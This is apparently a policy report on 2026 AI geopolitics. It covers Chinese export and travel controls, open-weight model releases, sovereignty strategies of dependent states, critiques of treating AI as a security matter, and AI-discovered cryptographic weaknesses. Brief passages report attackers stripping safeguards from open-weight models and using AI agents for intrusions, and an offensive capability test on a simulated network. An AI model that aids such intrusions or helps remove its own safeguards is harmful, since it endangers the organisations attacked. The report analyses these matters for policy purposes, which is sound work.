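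Safety is a good explanation for the ban on tools that write malicious code, but a poor one for the rules on large models. If the weights of Kimi K3 were dangerous in the wrong hands, it would make little sense to automatically license publishing them to everyone while reviewing a private sale to one foreign company. The rules make more sense as protection for commercial know-how. Xi does not separate the two aims, and said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property is a matter of national security. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors, quoted in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), noted that AI, solar power and biotechnology are all industries in which China has a growing edge.

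### Who may travel

The catalogue covers technology but not the engineers who know how it works. Beijing relies on foreign travel controls for these engineers, as it has long done for nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies. State-owned companies often hold their senior managers' passports.

Chinese authorities extended travel controls to private AI companies in stages, and most of what is known about this comes from anonymous sources. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States but had not forbidden it. Some engineers at private companies already had to report their foreign trips.

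In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some of these people, at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed approval before any trip abroad. Its report, carried by The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, relied on anonymous sources. They said that government agencies, which they did not name, chose people for their critical importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. Bloomberg could not establish how many people the rule covered or which roles officials might add. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to its questions.

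In September Bloomberg reported, again from anonymous sources, that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. Two of the sources said officials had already notified several people (The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, 2026). It was unclear whether the rule applied to the families of everyone on the original list. The sources gave no reason for including relatives, but an executive whose family is in China is presumably less likely to settle abroad.

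Separate public rules on exit bans took effect on 15 September. They allow the authorities to stop people from leaving in cases that range from criminal investigations to possible breaches of industrial and technological security. An exit ban stops a named person, as it did with the founders of Manus, while the approval system reported by Bloomberg applies to people who have not been accused of anything. If the reports are accurate, engineers can lose the freedom to travel because they have become good at their jobs, and they have no published standard to consult.

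Bloomberg's sources said the travel limits were not necessarily a response to Manus, though preventing technology leaks was a central aim of both the limits and the government's action on Manus.

### Why the weights go out

A DeepSeek researcher may need permission to visit Thailand, even though anyone there can download the model the researcher helped build. A government might accept this for several reasons.

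An engineer knows more than a foreign laboratory can learn from a model's weights. ChinaTalk notes that most leading Chinese companies publish their weights but not their training data, the way they prepared it or their training code. A foreign laboratory that downloads the weights can run and fine-tune the model, but it cannot repeat the training. An engineer who moves to that laboratory could help it build the next model. Weights also lose value quickly, because Chinese developers release better ones every few months. However, some of what engineers know is already public, since these companies also publish their models' designs and many of their methods.

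The shortage of chips is another reason to release open-weight models. A company that sells access to a closed model needs enough chips to serve every customer, while people who download an open-weight model use their own. Foreign developers also improve the model at their own expense. Yoon, in *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models*, a 2025 commentary for the *Financial Times*, adds that free models threaten American companies, which need customers to pay for closed ones.

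Releasing open-weight models also gives China influence without requiring an export licence. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives the example of Rakuten AI 3.0, which Japan's Rakuten launched in March 2026 as the country's largest model, with some public funding. Its configuration files showed that it was built on DeepSeek's V3. In July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which gives China an institution for promoting its models abroad.

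The policy came partly from private companies, however, which chose to publish their weights, and the state let them. In *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, published in his newsletter Transpacifica, the Stanford researcher Graham Webster points out that the government already had the power to stop them. He takes its restraint to mean that officials were not worried enough about the security risks to intervene.

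### The 2026 reconsideration

Webster was responding to a July 2026 Reuters report based on three anonymous sources. MOFCOM had reportedly led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, which makes the open-weight GLM models, about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. Two of the sources said the limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would ever take effect.

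Later that month Xi publicly took the opposite position. On 17 July, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, he urged an AI conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". In the same speech he warned about how fast AI was advancing, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

The October draft satisfies both concerns, at least on paper. MOFCOM says automatic licences will let companies publish weights almost as soon as they apply. On 22 October a social media account run by China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and completed open-source releases, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The broadcaster has an interest in showing that the system works smoothly, but the releases did go ahead within a week.

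Even when a licence is automatic, officials can later attach conditions or stop granting it. In the newspaper column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke concludes that Beijing is not cutting off its open models but is making clear that it can.

Companies have already become more careful. In November Alibaba released the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent removed some hacking abilities from its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The draft is probably only part of the explanation. Alibaba had already kept a top model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons. The security company CrowdStrike had also reported in October that hackers used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations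 in 14 countries.

Beijing cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. A bank in Jakarta that runs Kimi K3 on its own servers can keep using it whatever Chinese ministries decide, but it may need their consent to get the next version.

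## The case made by states that depend on foreign AI

The bank in Jakarta that may need Beijing's consent for its next model would have a similar problem with an American model. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers, because the US government had ordered it to keep foreigners from using them. Like Washington and Beijing, governments without a frontier developer of their own fear that rivals will steal their technology, but they therefore also fear that a supplier will stop selling to them.

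States that depend on foreign AI usually call the remedy AI sovereignty, meaning the ability to obtain, run and govern AI without needing another state's permission. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), from the Bennett School, a policy institute at the University of Cambridge, calls it a "fuzzy political term of art for not becoming an economic hostage".

### The danger of being cut off

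Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), of the University of Surrey, give the fullest version of the argument in *Sovereign by necessity?*, focusing mainly on cyber security. They note that the best models can find weaknesses in software, which helps both defenders and attackers of a hospital or a power grid. Most countries reach those models through a foreign company's servers, and a foreign government can cut off that access within days. Attackers are much harder to cut off. They can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, or use closed ones through ordinary accounts, as a Chinese state-sponsored group did in 2025 when it used Anthropic's coding agent to target about thirty organisations. A country could therefore lose the best tools for defence while its enemies kept nearly equal tools for attack.

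Woodward and Rogoyski admit that this danger lies mostly in the future, since most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software. They add that it differs from an ordinary supplier going out of business because the supplier cannot fix the problem, and the government that caused it can restore access country by country and ask for something in return.

States that depend on foreign AI compare frontier AI to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe then paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington.

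States that depend on foreign AI see the four inputs as more tightly linked than American officials do. They fear that they cannot replace a missing input with another, while American officials fear that a rival can. A data centre in Lyon needs chips, a model that its owner is allowed to run, and engineers who can keep both working, and losing any one of them can make the others useless. The phrase "only as strong as their weakest link" fits this situation better than it fits China's. However, some losses take effect faster than others. Installed chips keep working after an embargo, but a provider can cut off access to a closed model the same day.

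The problem also extends to the people who build models. *AI in the grip of state control?*, a column in the Indian newspaper Mint, points out that the June order covered foreign researchers in American laboratories, although foreign talent helped build America's lead.

States that depend on foreign AI worry about the content of training data as well as its supply. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) describes a model from Taiwan's national academy that gave the date of National Day as 1 October, which is China's National Day, not Taiwan's. Training data from China probably contributed to the mistake. Taiwan's government had already begun funding a separate model, partly to counter Chinese chatbots. Developers tuned the $7.4 million model on Taiwanese government and media text.

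### Who changed policy after the June order

Companies soon used the order to market their products. Tokyo's Sakana AI launched Fugu, a small model that divides a task among other companies' models. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* promises "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", though the company said the timing of the launch was "entirely coincidental", according to The Next Web's *A Tokyo startup and a Beijing security firm just launched AI tools* (2026). Fugu would help a customer if one developer withdrew its model, but much less if Washington restricted all the leading American models at once, because Fugu needs good models to send work to.

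In Brazil, Estado de Minas' *Restrição de IA nos EUA gera alerta sobre soberania digital* (2026) presents the order as a warning to Brazilian business. It quotes only an executive of a Brazilian cloud company and ends with the company's web address. The executive reasonably argues that a government able to block a model could also block foreign cloud services, but a Brazilian cloud would not have given anyone access to Fable 5.

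Governments mostly responded by asking for their access back. The European Commission said Washington should not discriminate against trusted partners (Bertuzzi, *AI takes centre stage at G7*, Euronews, 2026). The EU had been about to join Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative, when the order cut Europeans off along with everyone else. French President Emmanuel Macron called the order "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI (Newsday, 2026). He also looked for a way to give allies access through approved partners (*Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models*, Bloomberg, 2026).

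Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, asked Washington to explain the usage restrictions. She also said that nothing had changed for the Japanese government and some financial institutions, whose access depended on an agreement between the finance ministry and the US Treasury (Diario Libre's *Japón pide explicaciones a EE. UU. por restricciones de uso* (2026)). If that was right, an agreement between governments protected its users better than a commercial contract did.

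Large spending plans followed, but several had begun earlier:

- **European Union:** the Commission presented its package on technological sovereignty a few days before the order.
- **Japan:** on 30 June the government announced support for a domestic model from Noetra, a consortium that includes SoftBank and Sony. It will reportedly provide up to 1 trillion yen ($6.2 billion) over five years. Chen (2026), in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI*, reports 387.3 billion yen for the first year, with later payments tied to progress. The ruling party had published its proposals for technological independence in May, and a government could hardly design such a project in 18 days.
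- **Brazil:** on 29 June the Brazilian arm of MeetKai, a Los Angeles company, announced that it had won a "Sovereign AI" tender from Serpro, the federal government's technology company (MeetKai (2026)). Serpro must have begun the tender well before the order.

The Brazilian case also shows how loosely people use the word "sovereign". Exame's *Como o Brasil está criando projetos para uma IA soberana* (2026), partner content that defends the deal, stresses that the data will stay in Brazil and that the state bears no financial liability. Brazil's federal audit court was examining the contract by November.

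President Lula's aims have shifted. In August he said Brazil was ready for AI without competing with China or the United States (Abrão, 2026, *Lula defende soberania digital e diz que Brasil está pronto*). In September he told business leaders that Brazil could compete with both, and that he wanted a Brazilian AI and data centre so as not to have to choose between them (Veja, *Lula defende IA brasileira para sair de disputa entre EUA e China*).

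The order therefore seems to have strengthened support for existing plans more than it produced new ones. Macron's promise of extra money is the clearest exception, and it came with few details.

### The European Union

The European Commission linked the fear of theft to the fear of being cut off three years before the June order. Its European Economic Security Strategy of June 2023 named four risks: fragile supply chains, attacks on critical infrastructure, leaks of technology, and the use of economic dependence as a weapon. The Commission proposed to make European industry more competitive, protect it from these risks, and work with partners who shared the concern. That October, it chose AI, advanced chips, quantum technology and biotechnology as the four technologies that member states should assess first.

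In December 2025 the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief added what they called an economic security doctrine. The 2023 strategy had mainly asked member states to study the risks, while the doctrine asks them to use their existing powers sooner and more consistently, in areas including foreign investment, critical technologies, sensitive data and dependence on foreign goods and services.

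For researchers, the main text is a recommendation on research security that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted in May 2024. It covers three dangers:

- the transfer of knowledge that could harm European security, for example through a foreign army's use of it;
- foreign interference in research, such as pressure on students to censor themselves;
- the use of European research to violate fundamental rights.

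The Council asks universities to assess a project's subject, the partner's links to a foreign military, and the law in the partner's country before they agree to the project. It tells governments not to single out researchers by nationality and leaves most decisions to the universities. Its guidance is also not binding, so a Chinese doctoral student in machine learning may face careful checks in one member state and almost none in the next.

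The EU's plans for computing power are the most expensive part. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the InvestAI programme, which aims to raise 200 billion euros and to help build four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 processors each. Five would have about 500,000 in total, slightly fewer than the 550,000 already at SpaceX's Colossus 2. European industry pays about twice the American price for electricity, and the processors will come from abroad.

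Szczepanski (2026) argues in *Fable 5* that Europe has plans and strategies but lacks technological results. The Commission can describe all the inputs as one problem, but it lacks the authority to protect them together because security and education remain largely national responsibilities. Bertuzzi reports that European governments disagree about how far to go and how much to spend.

### South Korea and Taiwan

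South Korea has more to lose through theft than most dependent states, because Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the fast memory that AI chips need. Making that memory also gives it some protection against being cut off. After the June order, Dong-Ilbo's newspaper column *Who controls access to AI?* (2026) urged the country to rely less on foreign models, use several suppliers, and become a partner that others cannot do without. It gave the example of the Netherlands, which has a say in every major negotiation on export controls because of ASML. On this reasoning, memory technology gives South Korea leverage in negotiations, and a leak would reduce it.

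South Korea protects its technology mainly through the industrial technology protection act of 2006. The government lists more than 70 "national core technologies", including methods for designing and making advanced memory chips. A company that developed one with public research money needs approval to export it or to sell itself to a foreign buyer. A company that used only its own money must report its plans, and the government can stop them on security grounds. Since July 2025, anyone who leaks a core technology abroad has faced at least three years in prison and a fine of up to 6.5 billion won, about $4.7 million at the time.

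A second law, in force since August 2022, lets companies in strategic industries designate specialists and sign contracts barring them from joining foreign competitors for a set time. The companies can also ask for the specialists' travel records. These limits are milder than China's reported travel approvals, and they rest on a published law and a contract the specialist has signed.

Courts enforce non-compete agreements even when the competitor comes from an allied country. The United States is South Korea's main military ally, but in early 2024 a court in Seoul ordered a former SK Hynix memory designer to stop working for the American company Micron until a two-year agreement expired that July. The court set a penalty of 10 million won, then about $7,500, for each day the designer violated the order.

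Taiwan's rules are stricter and aim mainly at China. Amendments passed in 2022 made obtaining "national core key technologies" for China or another hostile foreign power a crime punishable by up to 12 years in prison. The list of these technologies published in 2023 included methods for making chips at 14 nanometres or finer. People who work on listed technologies with substantial government funding need official approval to visit China, both during the job and for three years after leaving it.

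### Vetting students in Britain and the Netherlands

Britain has checked foreign students since 2007 through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), which it created to keep knowledge about weapons of mass destruction from spreading. It extended the scheme to advanced conventional weapons in 2020 and to visiting researchers in 2021. Applicants describe their proposed research and past work to the Foreign Office and cannot get a visa for the course or job without its certificate.

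The scheme covers many postgraduate subjects in science and engineering, including AI, but exempts citizens of the EU, the United States, Japan, South Korea and a few other countries. A Chinese or Indian student who wants to take a doctorate in machine learning therefore needs a certificate that a French student on the same project does not need.

The Dutch government published a draft law in 2025 that would screen people based on the knowledge they want to work with, regardless of nationality. The government expected to check about 8,000 people a year. This would treat researchers more equally than screening by nationality and would also catch a European recruited by a foreign state, but officials would spend much of their time on people who pose no risk.

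### The terms the Gulf states accepted

The Gulf states have chosen to accept conditions in return for access to the most advanced American AI. G42, the main AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), sold its stakes in Chinese companies and agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. An agreement with the American and Emirati governments on security standards backed the investment.

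When the UAE and the United States announced their five-gigawatt AI campus in May 2025, the UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to Washington's and to stop American technology from being diverted. It also agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. That November the US Commerce Department authorised the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for G42, and the same number for Humain, Saudi Arabia's state AI company. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements. Qatar's agreement of November 2026 has similar terms.

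Woodward and Rogoyski put the UAE's AI investment since early 2024 at about $148 billion, and say the Saudi company Humain plans to spend more than $100 billion on data centres with a capacity of 2,200 megawatts. Neither country has gained independence as a result, because the chips are still American and governed by American law.

But the conditions have left the UAE some freedom over models. It publishes its own open-weight family, Falcon. It has limited its dealings with Chinese hardware suppliers but still builds its national model on Chinese weights.

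### Is partial control worth paying for?

The main objection to all these efforts is that full sovereignty is unattainable. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, distinguishes a strong form, in which a country supplies all its own data, computing power, talent and energy, from a weak form, in which trusted allies control some of them. Späth (2026), in the Austrian Institute for International Affairs paper *The Great AI Game*, calls the strong form implausible for almost every state because one or two suppliers dominate several of the inputs.

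Woodward and Rogoyski expect a single training run for a large frontier model to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and the chips soon need replacing. A state that matched the frontier once would have to spend even more to stay there.

Much of the spending may also do little to make countries independent. According to an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, about 70 per cent of national AI projects involve a foreign partner, usually an American one. A country that builds its own data centres to escape American cloud companies often depends on American chips instead. Woodward and Rogoyski add that a poor country would almost certainly gain more security today by spending on ordinary cyber defences than on training models.

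The reply is that few of these states need full control. Späth thinks they should choose and negotiate their dependencies, an aim he calls managed dependency. Woodward and Rogoyski set out four kinds of partial control that a state with no frontier developer could afford:

| Form of control | What the state does | Rough cost | Danger it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running models | Keeps its own data centre for government and critical services, with open-weight or licensed models | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of a foreign service |
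| Data and law | Controls sensitive data and can audit the systems that use it | Modest, mostly legal work | Foreign access to the data |
| National models | Fine-tunes open-weight models for its own languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Neglect by foreign developers |
| Testing and talent | Trains people who can test, adapt and run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use what it buys |

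They also recommend keeping copies of open-weight models on domestic servers, because a foreign government can close a download site as easily as an online service. Moonshot AI advises customers to run its Kimi K3 model on at least 64 processors, which would cost $2 million to $3 million at the price Woodward and Rogoyski give for a large cluster. A small country could afford several such machines, though it would need many more to serve its whole civil service. Neighbouring countries can share the expense, as EU members already do with supercomputers.

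Britain follows roughly this plan. It has committed £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030, and a group of British companies is building an open-weight national model. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests other companies' models. The country's largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI, draws about five megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

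The open-weight fallback is weakest in cyber security, the field that worries Woodward and Rogoyski most. In July 2026 British and American government testers ran models through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The open-weight Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven of ten. A defender who had to fall back on Kimi K3 would therefore have a noticeably worse tool for finding the routes an attacker might take, although routine work such as sorting security alerts and deciding which software to patch first does not need a frontier model. The supply of new versions is also uncertain, because China is considering licences for open-weight releases and in July Washington reportedly considered restricting Chinese open models.

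Buying access from companies in both countries and keeping an open-weight model in reserve would reduce these risks further. Woodward and Rogoyski also want governments to negotiate for published criteria, advance notice and exemptions for allies. Japan's agreement with the US Treasury suggests that governments can get such terms, at least for a close ally and a short list of users.

The argument is more convincing for less expensive projects. If cut-offs turn out to be rare and brief, a reserve system costing a few tens of millions of dollars will still have been cheap insurance for a government's essential services. But a gigafactory that costs billions and runs on imported chips has to be justified mainly by the research and business it makes possible.

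## The case against treating AI inputs as a security matter

Officials in Washington, Beijing, Brussels and Seoul disagree about which AI inputs to guard and against whom, but they agree that the inputs are a security matter. Some scholars, civil-liberties lawyers and cryptographers see that framing as a problem because of how governments and companies use the "security" label. Hardly any of these critics deny that AI has military uses or that foreign spies want it.

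### A label with no natural limit

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, who defined securitisation, were wary of it because they saw it as a failure to settle an issue through normal politics. That worry is stronger for AI. A missile has a finite list of parts, but AI is a general-purpose technology that hospitals, banks and armies all use, so almost anything that improves it also has some defence value. Data centres need electricity, chip plants need minerals, and models need mathematicians. An official who asks whether any of these inputs matters to national security will nearly always conclude that it does.

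Governments have already begun to widen what they treat as security. Pax Silica covers minerals and energy as well as chips, and Xi's concept of national security has grown from eleven fields to about twenty. Even critics of the AI industry list many security concerns. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a paper by Sitaraman and Pascal for a research centre at Vanderbilt University, says AI matters for competition with China, for warfare and because AI itself could cause a catastrophe. It also mentions counternarcotics, public health and election protection. Each item is reasonable, but together they leave little of AI outside security.

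Jinghan Zeng's *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) argued that Beijing used security language to mobilise local governments, companies, academics and the public behind its AI plans. Old anxieties about technological backwardness and the Party's concern for its survival made this language persuasive. Zeng warned that it could also undermine Beijing's aims for AI, and this now looks right on one point. The Chinese government wants foreigners to build on Chinese models, but its October 2026 draft would give officials a say over every major release, and that is a reason for foreign companies to hesitate.

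Defenders reply that the controls are limited in scope. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described the aim as a "small yard" of technologies behind a "high fence", and BIS set exact thresholds for chips. The controls can also be narrowed, as they were in November 2026, when BIS repealed the Framework for AI Diffusion and with it the general licence for closed model weights.

That reply is only partly convincing. The Trump administration dropped the framework because it hindered American sales, not because anyone had shown that foreign access to the weights was harmless. A fixed threshold also catches more models every year. The compute threshold in China's draft is roughly 75 times what Arcee used to train Trinity Large. If small developers' runs grow as fast as the largest ones, four- to fivefold a year, a Chinese company of Arcee's size would reach it in about three years.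 The ministries would then be licensing fairly ordinary models without having decided to. BIS's abandoned rule handled this better, because its threshold would have risen as open models improved.

### Who gains from the argument

Sitaraman, a law professor, and Pascal, a former White House official, describe an argument that has become common in Washington. The argument is that the United States must stay ahead of China and only its largest AI companies can keep it there, so regulation or antitrust action against them would hand China the lead. The only large government intervention this argument allows for is public funding of research that the companies can later sell. They cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in the *Washington Post* in 2024 that the future of AI would be either American-led or authoritarian, and that there was "no third option".

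Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments drop safety rules because they believe speed will make them secure. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, quotes OpenAI's March 2025 warning to the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Two months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which its supporters also defended as necessary to beat China, but it never became law.

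Abiri thinks the policy rests on false assumptions, one of which is that a lead gained by speed will last. The gap in performance between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Those figures overstate how close the two sides were, because small differences in score can hide large differences in ability, but the lead is still short in IFP's more recent estimate, at six and a half months. Abiri's argument that good regulation helps innovation is weaker. Much of the research on that question concerns environmental rules, and a car maker meeting an emissions standard is not much like a laboratory waiting for permission to release a model.

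A policy can be correct even if a company profits from it. AI companies also want different things. Tighter chip controls would benefit Anthropic but cost Nvidia a great deal of revenue, so either decision would hurt a large American company. Not all AI companies want less regulation, either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for regulation and slower development, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*.

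The critics use security arguments too. Sitaraman and Pascal want the US government to run data centres and models and to regulate the big AI companies like public utilities, and they present both proposals as good for national security. Abiri says that deregulation arms America's adversaries. If the critics' complaint is that security arguments help people get what they already wanted, it applies to them as well.

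A narrower point about who bears the burden still holds. Foreign buyers of chips face compulsory licences, while Trump's two June 2026 documents mostly offer American developers help. Sitaraman and Pascal would have predicted that pattern. The order that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a large exception, because an American company lost customers all over the world.

### Racing and talking

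Abiri's title refers to governments each dropping safeguards for fear that the others will, which leaves all of them less safe. Abiri expects cyberattacks and machine-made disinformation to spread first. After that, capable models could help small groups make biological weapons, unless governments require checks such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. In the long run, fear of coming second might lead states to deploy systems they cannot control.

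If the American lead is six and a half months, IFP's figure, and safety tests delay each release by three months, then a testing requirement in the United States alone would cut the lead to three and a half months. If both governments required tests, the lead would stay at six and a half months, but distrust prevents this. The lead would also stay the same if neither required them, but people in both countries would then be using untested models. The example also suggests that the United States could be somewhat cautious on its own, since it would still be ahead.

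Abiri argues against deregulation, though, and a government can restrict exports without loosening its rules at home. Supporters of chip controls can argue that the controls reduce the danger Abiri describes, because a longer lead gives American developers more time for tests. That holds only if the developers use the time that way. A longer lead also leaves Chinese laboratories further behind, which gives them more reason to skip tests.

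Events in 2026 count against a stronger version of the race argument, which holds that governments that treat AI as a security contest cannot cooperate on its dangers. After a September summit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. In the Chinese account, according to a December column by Thorbecke, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement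 released after the talks included this.

China and the United States were both tightening their controls at the time. China's commerce ministry published its draft catalogue between the two summits, and BIS's rule on rented chips took effect the same month as the Shenzhen meeting. Rivals can evidently restrict each other's access to AI and still discuss its risks. But the discussions have so far produced little beyond a channel and some general phrases. Biden and Xi went further on one point in November 2024, when both governments stated in writing that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

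The incident channel will be more useful if each side is willing to warn the other about a dangerous ability before an accident or attack reveals it. A government that regards its models as strategic assets will find that hard, because warning a rival also means disclosing what the models can do.

### Decisions that outsiders cannot check

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American civil-liberties group, makes a different complaint about Trump's memorandum NSPM-11. Biden's NSM-25, which it replaced, came with a framework that prohibited some government uses of AI, marked others as high-impact, and set minimum safeguards for them. EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 has no equivalent. It also objects that the memo refers to laws on the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens",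 although constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the United States.

EPIC is mainly concerned with how agencies use AI, but the same wording matters for the people who build it. NSPM-11 offers companies government help with vetting their staff, many of whom are not citizens. Researchers of Chinese origin have particular reason to worry.

The secrecy extends to unreleased models. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines them more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime and does not know why officials keep it quiet.

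The report, if accurate, is hard to reconcile with Trump's order of 2 June, which let companies decide whether to show the government their models before release. Officials may be relying on some other power, such as export-control law, or on companies' reluctance to offend them. In either case, a company whose release is blocked has little chance of winning in court, where judges tend to defer to the government on export controls. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials stopped a model because it was dangerous or for some worse reason.

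VandeHei still approves of the arrangement, calling it "smart, proactive thinking". The NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models for such dangers, and publishing what it finds could help attackers. Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, is also evidence against the broadest form of EPIC's argument. It was a national security document that included safeguards, so a government that treats AI as a security matter can choose to keep them.

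The government could keep models' dangerous capabilities secret and still publish the legal basis for its reviews, the number of models it has stopped and the process for appealing to a judge with a security clearance.

### The cryptography findings

Cryptography is the hardest case for people who favour openness, because in 2026 the same companies got good results from publishing and later had good reasons not to publish. Most encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Researchers have always tested encryption by publishing attacks on it, and they trust the systems that survive.

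Open publication worked much as it should in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. One was on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. The other was on HAWK, a digital signature method that was a candidate to become an American standard. ITWeb reports that the attack cut the estimated effort of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, a loss of 26 bits of security. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them did not harm the public.

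In the next disclosure, on 15 November, an Anthropic employee posted a 283-page paper on lattice problems to the chat channel of a cryptography workshop at MIT, and asked the group to share it only with close collaborators. Lattice problems are the basis of two new "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. According to CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic on AI*, rumours spread that Anthropic could break RSA-2048, an older method that protects much of the internet. The company published its results on 30 November. The new attack needs a quantum computer and is faster than existing methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses, while for keys in actual use it is much slower.

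In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) blames the commentators who would not wait for the disclosure. James Lyne, who runs the security training company SANS, told CNN there was plenty of blame to share and that the AI companies should have denied the rumours sooner. Both have a point, but sharing a startling paper with some experts and asking them to keep it fairly quiet was likely to start rumours.

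The findings that alarmed the US government were separate and are still secret. On 2 December the NSA disclosed that AI companies had made "recent discoveries" affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, and it urged a faster move to the post-quantum standards, according to Associated Press' *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). The next day, Britain's cyber security agency confirmed that the discovery was new and "valid" and concerned algorithms in current use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. Both governments said there was no immediate and widespread threat.

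The *New York Times* then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. According to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the agency did not immediately respond to questions about this. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. He writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough compute. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

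On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They did not mention the NSA's request or announce a pause. They argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which AFP took as a sign that the tests were continuing. Both companies have a commercial interest in avoiding limits on their research.

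They borrowed that argument from the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure of findings that threaten systems in use but opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that discoveries in mathematics will not stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on that.

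It therefore matters how soon others could make the same discoveries. VandeHei dates the private talks between the companies and the government to the summer. If a Chinese laboratory follows by IFP's figure of six and a half months, it could find the same weaknesses in early 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of that year, but Britain's targets are 2031 for the most important services and 2035 for everything else. The estimate is rough, because unreleased American models may be further ahead and Chinese laboratories have less compute for the search. Still, it suggests that secrecy is more likely to delay others by months than by years. Britain's agency says that its timetable is sufficient but under review, and that 70 per cent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection.

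The NSA's worry about theft is a strong reason to limit who can see the results, but a weaker reason to pause the research. A thief would get the method at once, while a rival working alone would have to find it. Adversaries are also storing encrypted messages now to read later, so the method will remain dangerous even after everyone has changed systems. If the companies stopped looking for weaknesses, however, defenders would learn of the next one later, perhaps from an attacker.

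Secrecy also prevents outside experts from checking which systems are safe. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, more than 20 cryptographers who assessed Anthropic's published papers, urged the AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had put in. The request appears in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by the blogger thezvi. A list of the systems that resisted would help engineers choose replacements, though omissions from it would also hint at which systems had failed. The companies could share the list with vetted cryptographers outside the government now, and publish it once the most exposed systems have moved to replacements.

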